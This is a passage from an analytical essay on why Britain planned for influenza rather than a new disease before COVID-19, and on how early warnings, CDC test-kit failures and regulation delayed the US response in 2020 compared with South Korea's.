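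## British planning for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, official British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. The last US threat assessment before COVID-19, by contrast, gave pandemics less than a page.

The fullest account of what followed comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal power to compel evidence. For its first report, it obtained more than 200 witness statements and questioned 68 witnesses. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

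### How Britain ranked its risks

The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the prime minister. Until 2019 one of its units, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, produced two classified lists of risks. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over the next five years. The National Security Risk Assessment covered wider dangers, including some abroad, over 20 years. In 2019 the secretariat merged the two and kept the name National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 the government has also published an unclassified version, the National Risk Register.

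Officials scored each risk for likelihood and impact, then plotted the scores on a grid with the worst risks in one corner. They based the scores on a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* defines this as a challenging version of the event, chosen after officials have excluded highly implausible ones. For coastal flooding, it might be the worst storm surge in a century, but not a wave that covers half the country.

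Using one scenario to represent a whole group of risks saved work and gave hospitals and local councils a common figure to plan for. The secretariat meant the scenario as an illustration, but Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the British response to H1N1 influenza had already reported unease that people might read it as a prediction.

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. The worst case was 750,000 deaths. British ministers had the kind of numerical forecast that American intelligence agencies never gave Congress. Even after the mild 2009 pandemic, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2010) kept pandemic disease as the highest risk on its grid and explained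 that the next strain could be worse.

### The entry for other new diseases

The classified assessments had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases other than influenza. Its numbers were far lower.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
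| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The public 2015 register, quoted in the blog Avian Flu Diary (2015), showed a similar gap, with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for influenza and about 100 for a new disease. By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom, over 1,000 times the 2019 figure for a new disease and a little more than a quarter of the 2019 figure for influenza.

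The low figure of 200 British deaths was based on SARS, which rarely spread without symptoms. It was a reasonable worst case for another SARS outbreak, but the expert committee that advised on the scenario in 2013 warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department nevertheless used SARS as its only model for a new disease other than influenza.

The two entries were also based on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza figure excluded their effect, which officials thought too hard to predict. The 2019 figure for a new disease rested on the assumption that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. In a scenario among the documents published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), infection control was likewise expected to contain a cluster of cases, with short, local disruption to health care, although the drafters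 accepted that an airborne disease might spread more widely. The reasoning was circular, because the low figure depended on tracing working but was also the reason nobody built a tracing system for a larger outbreak.

England set up four treatment centers for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for outbreaks, expected at most a few hundred cases of such a disease and never planned mass testing or mass contact tracing. Officials who worked on influenza had no such plans either, because they expected influenza to spread whatever they did. Neither set of plans therefore covered a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

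Several risk assessments also stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government did not produce it, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

### Planning for deaths

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also adopted it. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 percent of those people would die. In the United Kingdom's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. The aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

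Governments can try to limit an epidemic in two main ways. Mitigation slows the spread to relieve hospitals, but a similar number of people still catch the disease. Suppression reduces infections until the epidemic shrinks, so most people escape infection at least for a time. The 2011 strategy described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression. It described containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible. Healthy people were to carry on with normal life as far as possible, and the government would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice.

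Some officials noticed the gap. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Prime Minister David Cameron in October 2013 that departments used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record". Emma Reed, who took charge of emergency preparedness at the health department in 2018, testified that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

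Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that the government had wrongly assumed it could not stop a pandemic. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought a government also needs a plan for when control fails. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic and had not changed it.

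He was probably right about which error mattered more. A government equipped to test, trace and isolate large numbers of people with influenza would have had much of what it needed against COVID-19. If planners had added a coronavirus to the list but still expected that it could not be stopped, they would mainly have produced another plan for hospitals and mortuaries. The Obama administration's playbook listed coronaviruses, and the United States was still badly prepared.

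### Exercise Cygnus

The government tested its influenza plans in Exercise Cygnus, from October 18 to 20, 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 departments, the health services, the devolved governments, eight local planning groups and six prisons. They worked through four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario opened in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Like Crimson Contagion, it skipped the weeks in which a government might still limit the spread.

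In its report on the exercise, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Public Health England judged that the command structures were a sound basis for a response, but found that British plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of the written plans, and few understood what it would mean for half the population to be affected. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have required a great deal of support from a sector already short of capacity.

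Britain was therefore not ready for influenza either. Ministers could have known this more than three years before COVID-19, whereas American officials had only a few months between Crimson Contagion and the pandemic.

Few people outside government could act on the findings. *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (BreakingNews.ie, 2020) reports that nurses' representatives and private care home companies did not see the report, which became public only when it was leaked to The Guardian in May 2020. In October a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each", according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. An internal table from June 2020 shows that 14 of the 22 were still incomplete, though officials could have acted on each without finishing the work.

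The finished work included a draft pandemic influenza bill, which the government quickly adapted for COVID-19. In 2018, officials had also held a follow-up, Exercise Pica, to cover family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out. They had not finished plans to expand hospitals and social care, or a review of the 2011 strategy.

A smaller exercise had dealt more directly with the measures Britain lacked in 2020. In February 2016, officials and health staff in London rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The scenario grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on the South Korean response, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary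 isolation. The health department assigned none of them to anyone. Officials never completed the briefing paper or the plan for quarantine, and the association that represents local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

### No-deal Brexit and the missing subcommittee

Cameron set up a National Security Council in 2010. It concentrated on malicious threats, so he added a subcommittee for emergencies, including natural hazards, and put a cabinet minister, Oliver Letwin, in charge. In February 2017, under Theresa May, the subcommittee discussed pandemic influenza. Ministers agreed to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and to consider encouraging nonessential workers to stay home.

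Officials then created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but left all three ideas out of its plan. The subcommittee never met again, and the government formally removed it from the committee structure in July 2019, a year after John Bolton merged the White House biodefense directorate into a larger one. From then until the pandemic, no group of ministers oversaw this work across departments.

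The readiness board stopped meeting for a year from November 2018, while its staff worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency planning for Britain leaving the European Union without a trade deal. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told its minister that it had "paused all other activity" apart from a few essential tasks. Scotland's equivalent board did not meet for seven months. In Northern Ireland, officials stopped updating their plan for extra health and social care and had not resumed when COVID-19 arrived.

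Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. These were real benefits, but they did not replace the work that had stopped.

Brexit also explains less of the delay than the dates suggest. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat, was already warning that the health department had assigned too few people to the readiness board's program. The board missed its first deadline in early 2018, months before it stopped meeting. Hallett concluded that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. Finishing on time would have helped hospitals and care homes, but it would not have given Britain mass testing or quarantine, because the plan omitted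 the more radical measures.

### Overlapping bodies and unchallenged advice

The inquiry drew charts of everyone responsible for pandemic preparedness, which participants called "spaghetti diagrams". In England alone, two separate boards oversaw preparations for influenza. A program for dangerous new diseases ran alongside them, but nobody asked whether its isolation and tracing methods could work on a larger scale. Local emergency planning groups followed police boundaries, while their health counterparts followed different ones. The emergency planning groups did not routinely invite local directors of public health.

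The health department was in charge of pandemic preparedness, but it could not order the Home Office to build quarantine facilities at the border or make the Treasury plan support for closed businesses. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic, although COVID-19 would cost the government an estimated £376 billion. Ranking influenza as the top risk gave nobody additional authority or money. The ranking also did not measure readiness, because it depended on how likely and how damaging influenza would be without countermeasures. It would have been the same with or without a national testing system.

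Hallett also blamed the advice ministers received. Scientific advisers had too little freedom to dissent and faced too little outside scrutiny, and "groupthink" often weakened their advice. Ministers heard a narrow range of opinion and did not question it enough. Sally Davies, the chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about extending the 2011 strategy beyond influenza. Hallett recommended regularly using "red teams" of outside experts to look for errors in official plans. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*, the teams would include economists and social scientists.

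### The defense from ministers and officials

Hammond told the inquiry that no government can plan for everything and that her secretariat lacked the staff to prepare many pandemic scenarios. The system was supposed to identify useful capabilities, such as extra hospital beds, and adapt them to whatever happened. Health officials summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Other witnesses defended the crowded structure, saying the people who worked in it understood it. George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a population to stay home for months.

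Hallett accepted part of this. She agreed with experts across the Western world that influenza was the greatest predictable danger from disease, and that it would have been unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown virus on the scale of COVID-19. Ministers who followed the experts' advice were not negligent in ranking influenza first.

The argument about limited staff is less convincing, because one more scenario, for a new respiratory disease that spread as widely as influenza, would have filled the largest gap. After SARS and MERS, it is hard to accept the claim by some departments and witnesses that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. An expert witness called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Adaptable plans were a good idea in principle, but a health system can adapt only what it already has, and Britain had no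 testing or tracing system it could expand.

### Reforms and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett's ten recommendations include a single cabinet-level committee for major emergencies, risk assessments that use a range of scenarios, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The UK Government's response in January 2025 included a tool for locating vulnerable groups and training in emergency roles for more than 4,000 people a year, according to Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned*.

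The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, covered political decisions during the pandemic and made 19 more recommendations. Hallett found that the response was often "too little, too late". NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments had done and failed to do. The inquiry report's first lesson for future emergencies was again to plan for several scenarios. The inquiry will keep publishing reports until 2027.

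In March 2026 the government replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports about £1 billion of investment in the new strategy. According to National Health Executive, the plans include mass testing and contact tracing services, and larger stocks of the chemicals and equipment that laboratories need early in an outbreak. Neither of the two entries in the old risk assessment covered these capabilities.

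The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) now covers pandemics from unknown pathogens, or "disease X", and rates them as catastrophic with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. It still assumes that up to half the population would have symptoms, as in the old influenza scenario.

The government rehearsed its new approach in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Every department took part, along with the devolved governments and local planning groups. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the main exercise days were September 18, October 9 and October 30, 2025, and they covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and mitigation once it had spread. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus included the early weeks. It simulated only one disease, but a ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) said the lessons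 would apply to others.

The first lessons from Pegasus went into the 2026 strategy. In January 2026 a minister said that a final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the government would publish its report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That would be more than a year after the main exercise days, whereas Hallett had recommended publishing findings within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six.

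## The first ten weeks of 2020 in the United States and South Korea

The forecasts, strategies and exercises before COVID-19 all gave strategic warning that a pandemic would probably come. Tactical warning of this particular pandemic began on December 30, 2019. That day ProMED, a public service through which doctors and health officials share news of outbreaks, posted a request for information about "undiagnosed pneumonia" in Wuhan, China. The post repeated an urgent notice from the city's health authorities that was already spreading online.

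According to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), an investigation by the Senate Homeland Security Committee's Democratic staff, the CDC saw the post the same day. A military health surveillance branch, a monitoring office at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Center for Medical Intelligence learned of the outbreak from the same post. None of them discovered the outbreak through classified information, and the virus had already been spreading in China for at least several weeks.

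On December 31 an analyst at the medical intelligence center entered the notice in a tracking tool and considered whether it justified a pandemic warning. The House Intelligence Committee found no earlier activity on the virus by any American intelligence agency.

ABC News gave a different account in April 2020, reporting that the medical intelligence center had warned of an epidemic in China as early as November 2019 and that the warning had reached the Pentagon's Joint Staff, the NSC and the White House. The center denied this, and defense officials later told Senate staff that no such report or briefing existed. The denial is probably accurate. Democrats ran both congressional inquiries and would have gained politically from showing that President Trump had ignored a November warning, but neither inquiry found one.

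However, the denial does not reflect well on the intelligence agencies. James Lawler, a former NSC director for biodefense, told Senate staff that the agencies should have been reporting unusual pneumonia in Wuhan in November and December, and called their silence an "intelligence failure".

### Detection programs that had already shrunk

The United States had reduced its ability to detect outbreaks abroad shortly before COVID-19 emerged. PREDICT, a government program begun in 2009, searched for animal viruses that could infect people and cause pandemics. Dahl notes that its funding ended in September 2019, three months before the ProMED post. The government announced an emergency extension of the program in April 2020.

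PREDICT probably would not have warned of the outbreak in December. Finding viruses in animals helps scientists recognize a dangerous one later, but it does not show that people in a particular city are falling ill.

The CDC's staff in China were better placed to hear that kind of news. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the agency had cut its staff there from about 47 to about 14 since Trump took office. In July 2019 it had also lost an American epidemiologist who trained Chinese field investigators and worked inside China's disease control agency. The CDC denied that this had delayed news of the outbreak. Its director, Robert Redfield, told Senate staff that George Gao, the head of the Chinese agency, "was in the dark" and learned of the outbreak when Redfield did. If that is true, an American in Gao's agency would not have heard about it much sooner, but might have learned more in January,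 when American officials were struggling to get any information.

Canada had a similar gap. Its Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searched large amounts of data for early signs of outbreaks, appears to have been inactive in the months before the pandemic.

### China's delays and the public clues

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 10, which let laboratories everywhere start designing tests. But the Chinese government withheld much else, including how widely the virus had spread. Redfield offered to send a CDC team, and China refused. Health secretary Alex Azar had little more success with China's health minister, who spoke without pause for 20 minutes of one 30-minute call. China did not officially acknowledge the American offer of help until January 29. Two American experts arrived in mid-February as part of a World Health Organization team.

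China could not hide every sign of how serious the outbreak was. On January 23 it locked down Wuhan and announced that it would build a 1,000-bed hospital there within days. Deborah Birx, who later coordinated the White House response, was then working on HIV in Africa for the State Department. She told Senate staff that the hospital convinced her the outbreak was "catastrophic". Melissa Harvey, who ran the health systems office at the Department of Homeland Security, said nobody needed an intelligence background to understand what building such a hospital meant.

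These clues were informative because a government will not close a city of millions or build a hospital in ten days for a small outbreak, though it can easily publish a false case count.

### What the president and Congress heard

Azar recalled telling the president on January 18 that the virus could be a serious threat to public health. More warnings followed over the next five weeks. The table lists the main ones, taken from the congressional reviews and Dahl's article.

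| Date in 2020 | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Intelligence briefer | The president | The virus "did not appear that deadly" |
| January 24 | National Center for Medical Intelligence | Readers of its intelligence reports | A "roughly even chance" of a global pandemic within four months |
| January 28 | Intelligence briefer, supported by deputy national security adviser Matthew Pottinger | The president | This would be "a really big thing" |
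| January 29 | Intelligence briefer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A warning about the virus |
| Early February | Intelligence analysts | The President's Daily Brief | Containment was unlikely to work |
| February 9 | A senior doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs | Senior health and homeland security officials | The virus was deadlier and spread more easily than H1N1, and the United States was a "couple of weeks" behind China |
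| Mid-February | Intelligence agencies | House and Senate intelligence committees | A classified briefing on the danger of a pandemic |
| February 25 | Nancy Messonnier of the CDC | The public | The virus would spread in the United States and severely disrupt daily life |

The record of the president's briefings is incomplete. CNN's *US intel agencies likely missed chances to investigate Covid pandemic's origin* (2022) reports that House investigators never saw the original daily briefs and relied on drafts and interviews. They believed the president's first formal briefing on the virus was probably on January 23.

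Trump later said that the intelligence agencies had described the virus in a "very non-threatening" way. That fairly describes the January 23 briefing, but not the warnings that followed. The January 24 forecast gave a probability and a time period, which the 2019 threat assessment had not, and it proved correct when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11. In February the virus was probably in the daily brief on four consecutive days, and analysts warned of a "global crisis prior to May".

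Some of the best information came from outside the intelligence agencies. In late January Pottinger heard from scientists in China that the virus was spreading out of control far beyond Wuhan and that about half of those infected had no symptoms. When he asked whether it would be as bad as SARS, his source replied, "don't think 2003, think 1918." Pottinger told the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, who quickly arranged for him to brief the president. Federal health officials were skeptical because they had never seen a respiratory disease spread so much without symptoms. In a study of health workers during the SARS outbreak, about 13 percent of cases had been asymptomatic.

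Pottinger also recommended restricting travel from China, over the objections of health, defense and economic officials. He estimated that restrictions would cut arrivals from about 20,000 a day to about 1,000. Trump agreed, and Azar announced the restrictions on January 31.

But travel restrictions could only delay the virus, and the administration used little of that time to prepare. On January 30 Trump told an audience in Michigan that the virus was "very well under control". Azar told the White House budget office in early February that the response would need a large appropriation, but the administration did not send the request to Congress until February 24. The White House did not announce its first nationwide measures to slow the spread until March 16, 55 days after the CDC announced the first American case.

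Trump seems to have understood the danger before then. In a recorded interview on February 7, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus passed through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus". Dahl points out that Trump may have learned this from the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, whom he had spoken to the day before, and not from his own intelligence agencies. In March Trump told Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid a panic. This may explain his cheerful tone in public, but not why the government waited to order masks, which it could have done without alarming anyone.

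Like the president, security agencies were slow to react. The Department of Homeland Security rated the immediate risk to the country as low until February 28, and the military's health surveillance branch did not raise its threat level until mid-March. The White House responded to Messonnier's February 25 public warning by requiring approval of all CDC briefings and guidance.

### How the CDC's test failed

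To judge these warnings, officials had to know whether the virus was already spreading in the United States. They needed a test to find out, and through February nearly all U.S. testing depended on the CDC.

The CDC's test used PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough of it to detect. The test had three components, each with short pieces of DNA that attach to one stretch of the virus's genetic code. N1 and N2 were designed to detect the new coronavirus, while N3 was designed to also detect related viruses such as SARS.

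By January 16 the CDC had a version that worked in its own laboratory in Atlanta, and it used this version to confirm the first American case. But samples had to travel to Atlanta and results took days. The agency therefore began making kits for state and local public health laboratories. The kits failed in several steps:

1. **Making the control.** To check a kit, a laboratory needs a "positive control", material that should always trigger a positive result. The CDC had no sample of the virus, and outside companies needed one to two weeks to make a synthetic substitute. A CDC facility known as the Core lab made it instead. The same facility also made the test's other ingredients, so even a trace of the control in the wrong tube could cause false positives.
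2. **Checking the kits.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the kit on February 4. In a final check on February 6, N3 gave one false positive. Stephen Lindstrom, who led the laboratory that designed the test, repeated the check five times without seeing the error again and approved the kits. The CDC shipped them the same day.
3. **Failing in the field.** On February 8 Nebraska's public health laboratory reported a problem. By February 21, of the 93 laboratories with kits, 36 had reported false positives or similar trouble with N3 and six with N1. Only seven had told the CDC that their kits worked.
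4. **Replacing them.** The CDC first made new kits itself, and these were faulty too. Lindstrom's team submitted orders to two companies on February 15, but the agency did not place them until February 20 and 21. New kits reached the first laboratories at the end of the month.

Fortune (2020) reported that only 12 US laboratories could test for the virus until the last week of February, and that 31 could by February 29. Senate staff put the testing delay at three weeks or more.

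CDC officials still disagree about the cause. Lindstrom blamed contamination in the Core lab, and said that leftover N1 material that had never left that lab contained traces of the control. HHS lawyers initially found that his own laboratory was the more likely source. An FDA official who visited on February 22 had found that it was handling patients' samples, some of them positive, in the same place where the CDC was preparing kits. In 2021 a group of CDC scientists concluded that N1 was contaminated and N3 was badly designed. Lindstrom rejects that conclusion too, and a commercial laboratory that used N3 for a month reported no problems with it.

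It is easier to establish that the CDC handled the test kit poorly. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the CDC had no guidance for developing a test kit, gave the lead laboratory few resources, and left a gap in oversight as the emergency grew. The CDC's own review concluded that staff performed the final check incorrectly and discovered the error only after releasing the kits for shipment. It put the failure rate at 33 percent, which Lindstrom disputes. It also found that the CDC did not recall the kits or alert the laboratories.

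A simpler test without the N3 component might have saved much of the lost time. Most of the reported problems involved N3, and laboratories could detect the new virus without it, but the CDC did not formally ask the FDA to remove it until March 4.

### Why other laboratories could not fill the gap

A faulty kit from one supplier would not normally stop American hospitals and universities from testing, because they often design their own tests and the FDA seldom requires them to get its approval first. But after Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31, a laboratory needed an emergency use authorization before it could use its own coronavirus test on patients. Although these authorizations are meant to put new products into use quickly, the requirement added a barrier for laboratories that could normally have started on their own.

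For example, the Seattle Flu Study, a University of Washington research project that was already collecting swabs from the community, had a coronavirus test ready on February 7 but did not receive permission to run it on samples until February 24. On February 27 it found the first evidence of the virus spreading within an American community. CDC guidance barred the researchers from telling the patient, so they consulted their ethics board and informed the hospital and local health officials. On March 9 they learned that they had to stop testing because their laboratory lacked the federal certification for reporting results to patients. Washington State certified the laboratory two weeks later.

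On February 24 the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. Five days later the FDA allowed certified advanced laboratories to start testing before applying for authorization. LabCorp and Quest, two large commercial laboratory companies, began testing on March 6 and March 9. By early April commercial laboratories were running more than 80 percent of the country's tests.

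FDA officials deny that their rules caused the delay. They told Senate staff that any laboratory could have applied at any time, and that few had finished developing a test by the end of February. Companies also had commercial reasons to wait. The government had not promised to buy their tests or pay for their use, and the CDC had not told them how much demand to expect. The rules and the commercial reasons both contributed to the delay, since a company is unlikely to hurry to develop a test that it doubts it can use or sell. The quick start after February 29 suggests that the rules mattered.

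The CDC's testing criteria hid both the shortage of testing capacity and the spread of the virus. Until February 27, the CDC generally tested only people with symptoms who had recently been in China or near someone with a confirmed case. Yet its figures from February 7 showed that most confirmed patients outside mainland China had not been there or had an unknown travel history. An HHS slide from February 26 called testing capacity "more than adequate to meet current demands". The CDC could process 400 samples a day, which was enough only because so few people qualified for testing. Officials took the small number of positive results as evidence that the virus was not spreading.

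By February 29 the CDC had tested 1,195 people. The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022) estimated that tens of thousands of Americans were probably infected by then.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea and the United States both identified their first patients around January 20 (KFF Health News, *'We Acted Like An Army'*, 2020). South Korea's advantage came mainly from its failure in the 2015 MERS outbreak, which killed 38 people and badly damaged the economy. ProPublica's *How South Korea Scaled Coronavirus Testing While the US Fell Dangerously Behind* describes how MERS patients went from hospital to hospital looking for someone who could test them. Nearly half of those infected caught the disease in hospitals.

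The government then changed the law so that it could approve tests almost immediately in an emergency. Gye Cheol Kwon, who chaired the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine, told ProPublica that the system was meant for "timely and practical use of unapproved diagnostic products" when no approved test existed.

Officials used the new power on January 27, when the country had four confirmed cases. Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a reprinted Reuters report, says that officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from Lunar New Year celebrations to a meeting at Seoul's main train station. The officials said the country needed a test at once and promised swift approval. The Week reports that the government approved the first company's test a week later and a second on February 12. Within weeks, four companies were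 making tests from a design published by the World Health Organization, and the country could test 10,000 people a day.

The White House did not hold a similar meeting with the heads of commercial laboratories until early March, about five weeks after the one in Seoul. Pottinger told Senate staff that the United States would have had a serious problem even if the CDC's first kit had worked, because the CDC does not make tests on a large scale. South Korea's example supports this view. Its officials had several manufacturers and could tolerate the failure of one, so they did not need a better government laboratory.

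The table compares the two countries on the dates for which both have figures. It uses populations of 51 million for South Korea and 329 million for the United States. The American count for February includes only people the CDC tested.

| Date in 2020 | South Korea: people tested | Per million | United States: people tested | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 29 | No matching figure | | 1,195 | 4 |
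| About March 18 | 290,000 | 5,700 | 71,000 | 220 |
| March 20 | 300,000 | 5,900 | 170,000 | 520 |

The March 20 figures come from Caixin Global's *Why South Korea Is Winning Its Covid-19 Fight* (2020), and the American one is an estimate by Birx. Some of the apparent two-day jump probably reflects a different way of counting. South Korea's per-person figure was still about 26 times the American one on the first March date and 11 times on the second. The gap had been far wider in February, when early cases were easiest to trace.

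Some accounts exaggerate how quickly South Korea expanded testing. Senate staff repeat a government figure of about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. At that rate the country would have run more than 500,000 tests over the next four weeks, but ProPublica put the total at 248,000 on March 14. Caixin Global more plausibly gives 20,000 as the peak daily capacity and 12,000 as the average.

Testing also worked in South Korea because officials could act on the results. They used cellphone records, credit card receipts and other private data to trace the movements of infected people, and published the details without names. Kwon called this a "double edged sword" that made the public more anxious, but thought the virus would have spread faster otherwise. Approving tests quickly risks approving some that are inaccurate. After the FDA relaxed its rules, it found that some American laboratories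 had not properly checked their tests.

### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 two American organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, and South Korea ranked ninth with 70.2. The United States also had the highest score for early detection and reporting, at 98.2.

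Four months later the United States could barely detect the virus. The index was based on public information, such as whether a country had capable laboratories, a surveillance system and a plan, and the United States had all three. But public documents could not have shown that the CDC lacked procedures for making a test kit, or that emergency rules would keep university laboratories out of testing. The index also was not designed to predict whether a president would act on a warning.

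The index's creators replied that ranking first did not mean the United States was ready. The average score was only about 40, and they had reported that no country was fully prepared. They had also identified some American weaknesses, including low public confidence in government and poor access to health care, a measure on which the country ranked 175th.

Later studies differ on whether the scores predicted how well countries fared. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in The Lancet and found no meaningful link between such indices and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the index, defended it in BMJ Global Health. They pointed out that well-prepared countries tend to have older populations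 and to count their dead more completely, which makes their results look worse. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, though the United States still had far more than expected from its score.

The defense is reasonable for countries in general, since a country with no laboratories cannot test anyone. The American case shows that a country can score high and still have a single point of failure. Rehearsing a failure of the CDC's test would have revealed more about American readiness than counting the country's laboratories.

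### Was it an intelligence failure?

Dahl counts the pandemic as an intelligence failure like Pearl Harbor and September 11, and he blames public health surveillance as well as the spy agencies. The CDC's surveillance missed at least half of the early cases that entered the country. Dahl adds in Just Security that nobody in the US government was prepared to combine the available data on the virus's spread, so Johns Hopkins University built the dashboard that people used.

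The congressional reviews support him on the first weeks. House investigators found that analysts received no valuable secretly collected intelligence on the virus until late January, and that analysts at the medical intelligence center were by then frustrated at the lack of it. The first formal order for all the agencies to collect more came on January 29. Until then they relied on public reports, diplomats and their own experts. The agencies therefore contributed good judgment but almost no new facts, even though they specialize in discovering what foreign governments are hiding.

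The opposing view is that the agencies did their job and policymakers failed. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, praised the medical intelligence center's early alarm and wrote that the later warnings to the White House were "clear and unmistakable". Many of Dahl's former colleagues agree. In a Georgetown University Press interview, *Erik Dahl* (2023), he summarizes their position as being that they gave warning, and that it is not up to intelligence officers to decide what to do about it.

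Dahl replies that this standard is too low. Someone raises an alarm before almost every disaster, so if a warning were enough, intelligence would almost never fail. He thinks the agencies' job is to help leaders avoid disaster and that they should push harder when leaders ignore them. Ikani (2024), reviewing Dahl's book *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure*, calls this view contentious among intelligence scholars. Some worry that analysts who press for action will become advocates for a policy and no longer be trusted to judge the evidence neutrally.

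Part of the dispute is about what "failure" means. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) proposes judging a warning on three scales: how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well it reached the right people, and how receptive they were. On these scales, the American analysis was late, but good from January 24 onward. Delivery was adequate, since the warnings reached the president within days. Receptivity was poor, apart from the travel restrictions.

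The medical intelligence center issued its forecast 25 days after the ProMED post, and the first nationwide measures came 52 days after the forecast. Roughly speaking, better intelligence could have shortened the first period, while the White House and the health agencies were mostly responsible for the length of the second. The second period was longer, but a day saved earlier is worth more when infections are multiplying.

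Dahl also argues that a different president would not have done better without earlier and more specific warning. He notes that many foreign governments and American states were slow too, so Trump's attitude cannot be the whole explanation. But South Korea is strong evidence against the claim that better warning was necessary. There is no sign that its officials knew much more about the virus on January 27 than the Americans did. They had the published genetic sequence, four patients and the news from Wuhan, and they called in the manufacturers. Unlike the Americans, they had also been through a recent epidemic that went badly and had changed a law because of it.

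Both of the main congressional reviews came from Democrats, so how they divide the blame should be read with some caution. Republicans mostly investigated where the virus came from. Dillinger's *House Covid-19 panel releases final report criticizing public health response* describes a Republican-led House subcommittee's 520-page report from December 2024, which concluded that the virus most likely came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The House Democrats' most damaging finding about the intelligence agencies is also relevant to the virus's origin. One of their investigators told CNN that secret reporting from the first days of the outbreak might have helped to settle the question.

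## Why warnings did not become preparations

The intelligence agencies and the White House share the blame for failures in the first ten weeks of 2020, but most of the missing preparations were already years overdue. The delay has at least seven explanations, and each fits some of the American and British cases better than others.

### Warnings too general to act on

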